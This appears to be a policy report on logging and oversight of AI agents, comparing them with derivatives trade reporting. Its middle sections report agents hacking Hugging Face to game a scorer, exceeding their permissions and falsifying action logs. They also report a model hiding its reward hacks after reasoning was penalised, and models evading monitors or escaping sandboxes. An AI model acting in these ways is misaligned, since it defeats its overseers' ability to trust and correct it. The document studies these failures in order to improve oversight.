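Guda and colleagues find a similar limit. They prove that checking a case's records can establish whether the agents followed the required controls, but only if every tool call passes through the logging checkpoint. If a script bypasses the checkpoint, the check can wrongly pass the case. They call this hazard "the dominant practical failure mode".

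Making a log tamper-evident takes little computation. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log for agents on personal computers that arranges fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain. The system processed a typical action in under 1.3 milliseconds and could handle about 400 actions a second. In a log of 10,000 entries, it needed only 448 bytes of data to prove that a particular entry was present. The log does not protect against someone who fully controls the machine. An independent record is harder to arrange, because another team or company has to keep it and agree to share it.

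### How much of the human side to record

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that more technical detail would not fix an entry like line 9. When people and AI systems share a task, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, reviews that are only a formality, and mistakes that nobody corrects. Ordinary logs do not record these, an omission the paper calls the interaction-trace gap. Its proposed format would add transfers of authority, the system's stated and actual roles, points of human review, attempts to correct errors, and the owner of the final decision. In Rivera's case, the log would have to show whether the decision ever passed to a credit officer.

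The paper illustrates its format with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples make it plausible that ordinary logs miss such failures, but they don't show how often.

Its legal argument, that ordinary logs do not satisfy Article 12 in these settings, is also open to doubt, because the article largely lets the provider decide which events to log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a narrower argument that seems stronger, which is that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 and still fail to show that the effective human oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

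*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company team that installed an open-source logging tool and could then trace its model calls and diagnose errors. The team found that the log identified the customer organisation that used the system, but not the individual who checked the result. The Act requires logs to identify that person only for remote biometric identification, so most providers have little legal pressure to add this detail. New log formats may also omit it. For example, Kainan and Hershman's signed record of an agent's work requires an accountable owner, but its field for human reviewers is optional.

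There are good reasons not to record everything about a review. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* would have to change its login and logging systems, and the team expected a possible conflict with data privacy. A log that stores an officer's name, reading time and screen would also track that employee's work in detail and create another copy of the applicant's financial information. In Europe, the problem is greater when several companies handle one application. Surapani and colleagues note that each has data-protection duties, but there is no shared way to combine their evidence.

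Careful design can reduce this conflict. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs, and restrict who can access it and how long it is kept. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, a filter replaced identifying details with tokens before anything reached the model, and the key to the tokens stayed inside the lender's controlled environment. The drawback was that people had to handle unusual cases that needed information outside the chosen fields. A lender can also chain only the fingerprints and store personal details separately, so that it can delete the details later without breaking the chain.

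Volume is a weaker objection for a log like Rivera's. At 100 cases a day and ten lines per case, the lender would log 1,000 lines a day, but an auditor with a case number would read only ten. Two more lines per case about the human review would add little, although storing every prompt and screen would add a lot. The cost of changing existing tools is a more serious objection, but a company can avoid most of it by including the fields from the start.

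For line 9, the lender could record a staff number, the facts shown to the officer and the officer's decision. The review system's separate login record could confirm that the officer was signed in, and only the personnel department would need the list that matches staff numbers to names.

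## Written reasoning as evidence: two cases from 2026

The action log in Rivera's case could not show whether the employment policy drove the model's answer, but a reasoning trace might. Two cases from 2026 help show how far overseers can rely on such traces. In one, outside investigators used them to work out why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. In the other, Google found that a penalty on written reasoning had made a model less open about its shortcuts.

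### The records from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its systems were saving the agents' actions and reasoning, but these records did not alert the company.

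OpenAI then let three outsiders study the records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sources:

- about 1.2 million entries from a software store that the agents had turned into a message board, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files;
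- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. Many were millions of tokens long, a token being a word or part of one.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is useful for finding agents that broke in but a poor way to learn what a typical agent did. The company later searched for every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

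To test whether this collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but they could see only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. Zhao recommends this kind of comparison with a second record, which was possible here because the board stored messages separately from the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

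The work took six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit and added the others after the investigators raised questions about the data.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in that time. If each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 90,000 words a day would need about 10,800 days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves. They estimate this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

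The AI readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. This is especially concerning because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

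### What the reasoning added to the actions

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, and their reasoning suggests they broke in mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An early news report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the exercises. That explanation fit the agents' actions, since they downloaded private data.

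An AI reader labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. As the main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or runs for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate. But the reasoning revealed an explanation that the downloads alone would not have suggested.

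The written reasoning also showed what some agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A reader with only an action log cannot distinguish an agent that misunderstood its permissions from one that wrote that it was exceeding them. The difference matters because clearer instructions might correct the first agent but probably not the second.

The reasoning also provided evidence about actions the agents did not take. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. An action log would not distinguish these agents from those that never considered it.

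The messages were also useful because they showed who had asked whom to do what. In nine of 30 randomly sampled runs, the investigators traced work back to assignments from a single coordinating agent. They needed both sources to follow a request from the agent that wrote it to the agent that acted on it.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries about actions, so logged actions cannot be assumed to be more reliable evidence than written reasoning. Agents had been testing ways to make the record differ from what ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and some agents described them openly in their reasoning. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

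By contrast, the agents did not seem inclined to manipulate their reasoning. The investigators do not know why, but suggest that one reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

OpenAI limited the investigation to a defined period and an agreed list of seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from the report. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. In LessWrong forum comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, some readers argued that these terms made the work not fully independent, and that using one of the models involved as the analyst would fail if models covered for each other.

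These objections are fair, but they weaken some findings more than others. A quotation in which an agent admits exceeding its permission is good evidence that at least one agent wrote such an admission. The finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people is weaker, because it depends on AI readers having missed nothing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the assessment informed the company's own analysis, so the work was still of some use to it.

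### How a penalty made a model's reasoning less candid

Google's case began with an error in training. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that detects the test and prints the expected answer. Developers often penalise this behaviour, which is called reward hacking.

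*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

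Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% increase was in their number. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while an overseer who searched the traces for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

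To see how this can happen, suppose a simplified scoring rule in which a solution earns one point if it passes the tests and loses one if the grader notices a shortcut. The grader can read the reasoning, but it misses the shortcut if it isn't mentioned there.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Solves the task properly, succeeding 40% of the time | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0 |
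| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1 |

Training favours the last row, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, mentioning a shortcut does not lower the model's score, so training does not push the model to stop mentioning it. Google's results fit this account. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

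The comparison makes the explanation fairly convincing, but it involved a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere. One reader in the LessWrong discussion also argues that training on reasoning is not always harmful. The reader attributes the harm to rewarding a model for completing a task while penalising it for honestly describing how it did so, and argues that a separate training stage that rewarded only readable reasoning would avoid this conflict. The argument is plausible, and it suggests that a rule requiring legible traces would be safer than one punishing what they contain.

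A law can change what companies want from a model. Suppose an authority fines an employer because its recruitment agent wrote "over fifty, rank lower". The employer will then prefer a model that never writes such sentences. A developer can supply one by penalising those sentences in training, which may be easier than removing the bias. The employer could also instruct the agent to leave age out of its reasoning, or turn the reasoning text off. If the authority instead bases the fine on the rejection rates of older applicants, hiding the bias in the reasoning text does not reduce the fine.

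Google's figures measure direct pressure in training, so they indicate the likely direction of this effect but not its size. A ban on penalising reasoning would probably be hard to enforce, because Google did so by accident despite its policy against it, and a deployer's log would not reveal such a mistake.

### How often traces reveal what drove an answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful trace would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

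Those models are old, and a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the percentages may not apply to an agent on a long task. Traces from longer tasks can be informative. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a review in which an AI read the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and detected many cases of cheating.

The two results are compatible. An overseer has good reason to investigate when a trace openly describes a shortcut, but a trace that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent. In Rivera's case, a trace citing the employment policy would not rule out that Rivera's postcode had also influenced the model.

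*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the monitoring of reasoning as promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. Measurements from 2026 support the warning about fragility. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

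One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was an estimated six minutes. Choosing a supplier or applying a lending rule is probably easier than such problems, so a model may be able to make many routine business decisions without writing down its reasons.

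The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured how well models can omit content when told to, but not how often they omit things in ordinary use.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. But in November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It also found that better base models and some design changes help models reason without writing. Neither ability proves that a model will hide anything, but OpenAI expects both trends to make models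 harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The decline varies across companies and over time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. How far a trace can be trusted therefore depends on the model that wrote it, which is another reason for a log to record the exact model version.

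### Which deployers receive the reasoning

How much reasoning text a company can log depends mainly on whose model it uses and whether it runs the model itself.

| Model | Reasoning text available to the deployer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted models | A summary, which many models return only on request |
| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary on request, but not the raw text |
| Google's hosted Gemini models | A summary on request, but not the raw text |
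| An open-weight model on the deployer's own computers | The full text |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its reasoning appears on the deployer's own machine. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the raw reasoning text. For some Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's documentation, the deployer must send back "thought signatures" with later requests. These encrypted records help the model continue its earlier reasoning, and the deployer can store them but cannot read them.

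Developers can also change how much of a model's reasoning they release. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Gemini's detailed reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, the company's tool for trying out its models. A deployer that relied on such text for its records would lose it through no decision of its own.

Developers have given commercial and safety reasons for withholding raw reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it argued that reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the company does not train it to comply with content policies, and said it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the traces. OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the Hugging Face investigation to protect intellectual property, which suggests that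 this concern remains. Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse.

Google's case strengthens the safety argument because it shows what can happen when developers try to clean up reasoning. The commercial argument justifies keeping traces from the public and competitors, but not from every overseer. OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises while controlling what they published. Regulators could require similar access for hosted models. The developer would keep the raw text for a fixed period, the deployer would log an identifier for it, and an investigator with the necessary legal power could read it at the developer's offices.

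In an investigation, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning because it may omit the one sentence that matters. In the Hugging Face case, an AI reader summarised how an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A routine summary of a recruitment agent's reasoning could similarly soften a remark about age.

### How overseers should use traces

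The case for requiring companies to log traces is that nothing else reveals as much about motive and knowledge. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. But deployers that receive only summaries could not meet a general requirement unless developers changed what they release. Such a requirement would also create large stores of personal information, because a trace about a loan or job application repeats details about the applicant.

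A second proposal is to log traces but never penalise what they contain. This is sound advice for developers training agents, but it would be hard to apply as a legal rule without exceptions. A court would want to consider evidence that an agent had recognised it lacked permission, and a company should not escape liability for harm because a trace helped to reveal it. A workable version would penalise conduct rather than what the agent wrote, so an employer would be liable for rejecting older applicants whether or not its agent had written about their age.

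Others would treat reasoning traces only as leads to check against actions. This fits the faithfulness tests, which found that traces are informative only when they openly admit something. It also guards against relying too heavily on one source. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

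Actions alone can also be inadequate evidence. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a restricted computer environment while an automated monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The test shows that an overseer who discards reasoning traces cannot count on actions to reveal everything, though it does not show whether a monitor that also read the reasoning would have done better.

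The best policy combines parts of all three proposals. Companies should keep traces where they can get them, developers should not penalise what the traces contain, and overseers should confirm a trace before relying on it. Motives are difficult to confirm because records such as bank statements don't show them. An overseer can sometimes test a motive by running the model again with one fact changed, much as researchers at Anthropic did with their hints. If the trace gives Rivera's seven months of employment as the reason for refusal, an auditor could resubmit the application several times with thirteen months instead. If the agents still refused, the stated reason would probably not be the real one.

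This test requires the same model version, the same documents and permission to use them. The investigators at OpenAI could not run it on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and restricted access to it.

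## Derivatives reporting in the United States and Europe since 2008

Under the AI Act, the companies that build and use an agent keep its logs. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and the European Union instead required firms to report their derivatives trades to central databases, and firms have done so for more than a decade. At first the US regulator could barely use the records. In Europe, where both parties report each trade, regulators could link the two reports for only about half of open trades at the end of 2020. European data has improved a great deal since 2024, and the reasons are relevant to the design of logging rules.

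### What the G20 asked for

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a swap, a common type of derivative, two parties agree to exchange payments over time. For example, an airline might pay a bank a fixed price for fuel each month and receive the market price. Before 2008, firms arranged many derivatives privately, or "over the counter", instead of on an exchange. Each firm knew its own contracts, but authorities could not see how the risks added up across the market.

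In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, met in Pittsburgh and committed to improving the over-the-counter derivatives market (G20, 2009). *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform* (Hamilton, 2009) lists the specific measures, one of which was that firms should report derivatives contracts to trade repositories. A trade repository, called a swap data repository in the United States, is a company that collects and stores reports of trades and gives authorities access to them.

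With such a database, a regulator could in principle add up everything one bank owed to all the others and notice a dangerous position before the bank failed. To do this, the regulator must be able to tell that reports from forty firms all concern the same bank and the same kind of contract.

### Why the CFTC could not find the London Whale

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made derivatives reporting mandatory in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, first required it for interest rate swaps and credit index swaps, around the start of 2013. That March, Commissioner O’Malia (2013) told an industry audience in *CFTC’s Implementation of Dodd-Frank* that CFTC staff "currently cannot find the London Whale in the current data files".

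"London Whale" was the nickname of a JPMorgan Chase trader whose bets on credit derivatives cost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012. His positions were large enough to move market prices, so they should have been among the easiest to spot. The losses came to light before reporting began, so O'Malia may have meant that staff could not have found a position like his. Either way, finding such positions was the main purpose of the database.

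O'Malia blamed the reporting rules, which told firms what to report but did not specify a data format. More than 70 swap dealers each used the format of their own internal systems. Suppose three dealers report swaps on the same credit index. One calls it "IG9 10Y", another "CDX NA 9 Dec 2017" and a third "4471-B". A trader would recognise the first two names, but a program that adds up positions would treat all three as different products, so a position spread across those dealers would look like three smaller ones.

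The rules also required over a thousand data fields for each swap, and firms left many of them empty. The CFTC received only thousands of swaps a day, but O'Malia said none of its computer programs could load the data without crashing.

The problems O'Malia described lasted beyond the first few months of reporting. A year after the speech, O'Malia, a critic of how the CFTC had carried out the Act, reported in *Disruptive Data* (2014) that the agency still could not measure the risks that the most important firms were running. It had no single database of swaps. Staff had to visit four repositories' portals, enter search terms and scroll through more than 200 columns for each swap. One repository estimated that it handled 60 million messages a week. Two economists worked full time to produce the CFTC's weekly swaps report.

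The firms had recorded the trades, and the CFTC had the right to see them. But it failed to link the records to one another, so it could not examine the data usefully.

### How the CFTC changed its rules

In August 2013 CFTC staff published guidance on 30 data elements for credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and planned three more phases of about the same size. The guidance was not binding, and the repositories kept some discretion over what firms reported until the CFTC rewrote its rules in 2020. The new rules reduced the number of fields and came with a common technical specification. Firms had to comply by May 2022, more than nine years after reporting began.

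The 2020 changes also dealt with accuracy. In the United States only one of the two parties reports a swap, so a repository has no second report to compare it with. The CFTC's *Certain swap data repository and data reporting requirements* (2020) changed how repositories confirm data with the two parties and made the reporting party responsible for verifying it. In 2024 the CFTC added a unique product identifier for interest rate, currency, credit and equity swaps. With this code, the three dealers in the example would all describe their index the same way.

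Even so, the two US derivatives regulators, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, write in their *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) that the complexity of their rules may have contributed significantly to inaccurate, incomplete and late data. The CFTC still requires up to 128 data elements. The agencies ask firms which of these they rarely fill in. They also invite firms to send figures on error rates, which suggests they may lack a good measure of the errors themselves. However, the request is part of an effort to simplify reporting, so the agencies have some reason to emphasize the current system's problems.

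A CFTC decision one month later suggests more confidence in the repository data. Since 2011 the agency had collected separate reports on large positions in physical commodity swaps, such as those on oil or wheat. ISDA, FIA and SIFMA (2026), three trade associations, quote its original promise that these reports would become unnecessary once the repositories could process position data well enough for effective oversight. On 17 July 2026 the CFTC ended the routine reports, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026) attributes the change to the maturity of the repository data. Firms must still keep the records and answer special requests for them.

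CFTC officials gave another reason, telling FTF News that the reports duplicated repository data and that the agency made "limited use" of them. So for some part of those fifteen years, swap dealers were filing daily reports that the agency seldom needed.

Correcting old data has been expensive too. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief for Swap Data Reporting Error Corrections* explains that firms have to correct errors even in swaps that have ended, including some that ended before the CFTC substantially changed the required fields. The CFTC has granted some relief from this duty, and the two agencies now ask whether firms should be able to ignore small errors. If a logging rule starts without common fields, companies will likewise have to leave their old records inconsistent or pay to convert them.

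### One trade, two reports

The EU's rules are in the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), and reporting under it began in February 2014. If both parties to a trade are in the EU, both generally have to report it by the next working day, and the repositories then compare the two reports. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, supervises the repositories, while national authorities supervise the firms. In 2025 about 184,000 parties reported 13.8 billion events, such as new trades, changes and valuations, according to the webinar slides for ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026).

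The comparison has two stages. Suppose that a French bank and a Dutch insurer agree on an interest rate swap, and each reports it:

| Field | Bank's report | Insurer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting party | Bank | Insurer |
| Other party | Insurer | Bank |
| Trade identifier | T-88 | T-88 |
| Amount | €10 million | €10 million |
| End date | 15 March 2030 | 15 May 2030 |

Pairing uses only the first three fields. Each party named the other, and both used the identifier T-88, so the repository can identify these as two reports of one trade. Matching compares the remaining details. The end dates differ, so the trade pairs but does not match. A regulator knows that at least one report is wrong, but has to ask the parties which one.

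If the insurer had used the identifier "NL-5521" instead, the repository would not have paired the two reports. It would have held what looked like two incomplete records, and nobody would have compared the end dates.

For several years ESMA published no overall figure for how often this comparison succeeded. In 2019 the trade publication Risk.net obtained one through a freedom of information request. Its article, *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, reported that only 40% of trades were properly matched. Some people in the market had feared a lower rate, but Risk.net questioned whether it was worth making both parties report.

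It is unclear what Risk.net's 40% figure measured. ESMA later put the pairing rate at the start of 2020 at around 40%. A trade has to pair before it can match, so the two figures together would mean that nearly every paired trade also matched, which seems unlikely. Risk.net's figure may have been a pairing rate, or it may have covered a different set of trades.

### What ESMA found in 2020

ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) was the regulator's first public account of the errors. The share of open derivatives for which the two parties' reports could be paired rose to 53% during 2020, leaving about 20 million unpaired. ESMA called this rate very low, given that the parties had to agree on only three fields.

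Some reports had no counterpart because the other party had apparently reported nothing. On any given day in 2020, ESMA found 3.2 to 3.7 million open derivatives where one firm had reported the trade and the other had reported no trades with that firm. These made up 8–9% of the derivatives that should have had two reports. Not all were violations, because some firms reported more than the law required and EU countries disagreed about what counted as a derivative.

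In other cases both firms reported, but in different units. ESMA gives the example of one party reporting 1,000 derivatives while the other reports one. This can happen when one firm reports every trade and the other reports only the resulting position. For instance, if a firm buys 100 identical contracts and later sells 40, it could accurately report either each trade or one position of 60. If its counterparty uses the other method, the two firms' reports will not pair.

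The values were also unreliable. Large firms must update the value of their open trades every day, because authorities need current values to judge what a firm would lose if the other party failed. Depending on the date, between 4 and 11 million open derivatives had not been updated in the previous month. Hundreds of thousands had last been updated between 2015 and 2018, and ESMA suspected that many of these trades had ended without anyone reporting it. Another 748 derivatives had valuation dates in the future.

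One firm's reporting errors could distort the data on a whole market. In the summer of 2020 the number of open equity contracts at one repository rose sharply, and ESMA traced the increase to a single party that was reporting incorrectly. ESMA also looked for implausible values, such as a contract worth more than €100 billion. Between August and December it sent national authorities 2,309 suspicious values in 25 notices and received feedback on 13 of them. Firms corrected several values and confirmed others as genuine.

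Few of these problems would have kept a report out of the database. The repositories reject reports that fail their validation rules, and in 2020 they rejected few. A date in May 2030 is a valid date even if the contract ends in March. Checking that every field in an agent log is present and correctly formatted would likewise reveal little about whether the entries are true.

### The improvement after 2024

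In 2024 the EU introduced revised rules, called EMIR Refit. Firms must now report in a common XML format, in which every value carries a standard label. Derivatives without an existing securities code also receive a unique product identifier, as in the United States.

ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), published in May 2026, tracks what happened next. Each indicator is the share of records with a particular fault:

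| Fault | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties report different numbers of open trades with each other | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of open positions with each other | About 55% | 10–12% |
| A report does not pair with one from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of new trades | About 50% | Below 20% |
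| The two parties report different numbers of new positions | About 45% | About 5% |
| The valuation is missing | Peaked above 25% in spring 2025 | About 10% |
| The valuation is out of date | 25% | Below 5% |
| The end date is blank or abnormal | About 11% | About 2% |
| The field for the firm responsible for reporting is wrong | 1.6% | 0.6% (January 2026) |

This is a large improvement, but the data is still far from clean. ESMA's threshold for these indicators is 5%, according to DTCC's *ESMA's 2024 Data Quality Report*, and the main reconciliation indicators are more than twice that. About 35 million derivatives are open on an average day, so a missing-valuation rate of 10% means roughly 3.5 million have no valuation.

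The published indicators also cover pairing better than matching. The table would count the swap between the bank and the insurer as a success because its two reports pair, and none of the indicators would show that the reports give different end dates. ESMA does publish matching indicators for a related system that covers securities lending and similar deals. In that system, failures to match loan and collateral details remain high and are falling slowly.

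The fall since mid-2024 is also measured from a time soon after the switch to the new format, when firms were still converting old trades. Pairing has clearly improved since 2020. The unpaired share at the end of 2025 would amount to around 4 million records, compared with 20 million five years earlier, although the departure of British firms had roughly halved the total in between. The differences in trade counts are harder to judge. In 2020 they affected 5.3–7.4% of derivatives between firms that had each reported something, and one-sided reporting affected another 8–9%. ESMA may calculate these figures differently now, but they suggest that some of the fall since mid-2024 was a recovery from the disruption of the switch.

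### Why did the data improve?

The common format may have helped, because it gives every firm the same labels and a repository no longer has to guess which value is the end date. But the format alone did not produce good data. Firms were already using it in mid-2024, when the indicators were poor, and missing valuations became more common under it in early 2025. A standard field makes an omission easy to detect, but someone still has to supply the value. Similarly, the two US agencies were still worried about accuracy four years after their common specification took effect.

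ESMA attributes much of the improvement to follow-up with firms. In the latest round, it asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 specific reporting problems. A year later, in November 2025, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of these cases, or 65%. National authorities had also contacted a small group of firms in 2019 about missing contract values, and about 65% of those firms had improved by the following year. This was before the new common format, so the format cannot explain that improvement.

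However, neither exercise had a comparison group. Authorities pick the firms with the worst data, and some of those firms would probably have improved anyway, because an unusually bad month is usually followed by a better one. ESMA could test this by comparing the firms it contacted with similar firms that nobody contacted.

The timing does not establish the cause either. The follow-up began around November 2024, and the indicators fell faster in the first months of 2025. But firms were also completing the conversion of old trades at about that time, and only 2% remained unconverted by February, according to DTCC, which runs a repository. A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data* describes EMIR reporting in 2025 as having reached a steady state, with stable rules, so leaving the rules unchanged for a year may also have helped.

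Another explanation is that data improves when people use it, though use seems to help only if someone reports the error to the firm that made it and checks that the firm has fixed it. In its announcement of the report, ESMA (2026) describes quality and use as reinforcing each other. This is plausible because an analyst adding up positions will notice a contract reported as worth €100 billion. ESMA keeps a list of the problems that users find, and users reported 87 in 2020. But authorities had been using EMIR data extensively since 2014, and pairing was still at about 40% six years later.

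Penalties are the least convincing explanation for the improvement in the data. In 2024, national authorities imposed only two sanctions or other measures for EMIR reporting failures, one in Finland and one in Germany. Only one was a fine, for €90,000, or less than 50 cents for each of the 184,000 reporting parties. In 2023, they had imposed seven measures and €342,705 in fines, so penalties were falling shortly before the data improved. The possibility of a fine may still have made firms more willing to answer an authority's letter.

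Most likely, the common format made errors easier to find, and follow-up got firms to correct them. The decline in missing valuations fits this explanation, because it came without a change of format, after supervisors pressed firms about valuations and the repositories added automated checks. If so, agent logs would need a technical standard, but an authority would also need staff to contact a company about a specific fault and check again a year later.

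### Who uses the data

European authorities use these records. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, they monitored EMIR data almost daily to follow conditions in derivatives markets and prepare possible responses. In 2023, when credit default swaps on European banks became volatile and several US regional banks came under stress, national authorities searched the data for firms in their own countries that might be exposed. Authorities also use the data for routine checks, such as whether a firm has sent trades through a central clearing house when the law requires it.

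Some of the most detailed uses combine several sources. ESMA staff studied funds that use derivatives to match the long-term obligations of pension schemes. The staff joined EMIR records to data on the funds and on their borrowing, recalculated the value of each interest rate swap after simulated interest rate shocks, and estimated how much cash the funds would have to pay. This work depends on recognising the same fund in three databases.

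The data has also shaped regulation. When ESMA had to propose new clearing thresholds, it used the reported positions to calculate which firms would exceed them. For new rules on publishing trades, it found that credit default swap trading was concentrated in standard five-year contracts and recent versions of the main European indices, and it set the publication delays accordingly.

These accounts come from the authorities that collect the data and have an interest in showing its value. ESMA describes no case in which an authority found a dangerous position in the records and acted in time to prevent harm, though confidentiality might be the reason. The same report also acknowledges drawbacks, and its part on the European Central Bank's financial stability work calls limitations in data quality "a significant impediment to fully exploiting these datasets".

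Derivatives data can be used extensively and still draw serious complaints, because errors matter more for some questions than for others. Suppose a fund has 100 open swaps and ten lack a valuation. If those ten are small, an estimate of the fund's total exposure will be close to the truth. If one of them is the fund's largest swap, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the analyst cannot tell from the totals which case applies. A chart of the whole market can still be useful despite many random errors, but an investigation of one firm may fail because a single record is missing. It may likewise be easier to use agent logs to monitor general trends than to explain what happened to one applicant.

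### The two systems against the six conditions

| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Yes, though at first in too many fields | Mostly, but some firms fail to report their side |
| Accurate and complete | No overall error rate, and regulators have doubts | Measured monthly, with main reconciliation faults at 10–12% |
| Linkable | Poor until common rules in 2022 and product codes in 2024 | Common format since 2024, but about one report in ten is unpaired |
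| Obtainable | Yes, but in 2014 only through four separate portals | Yes, within each authority's mandate |
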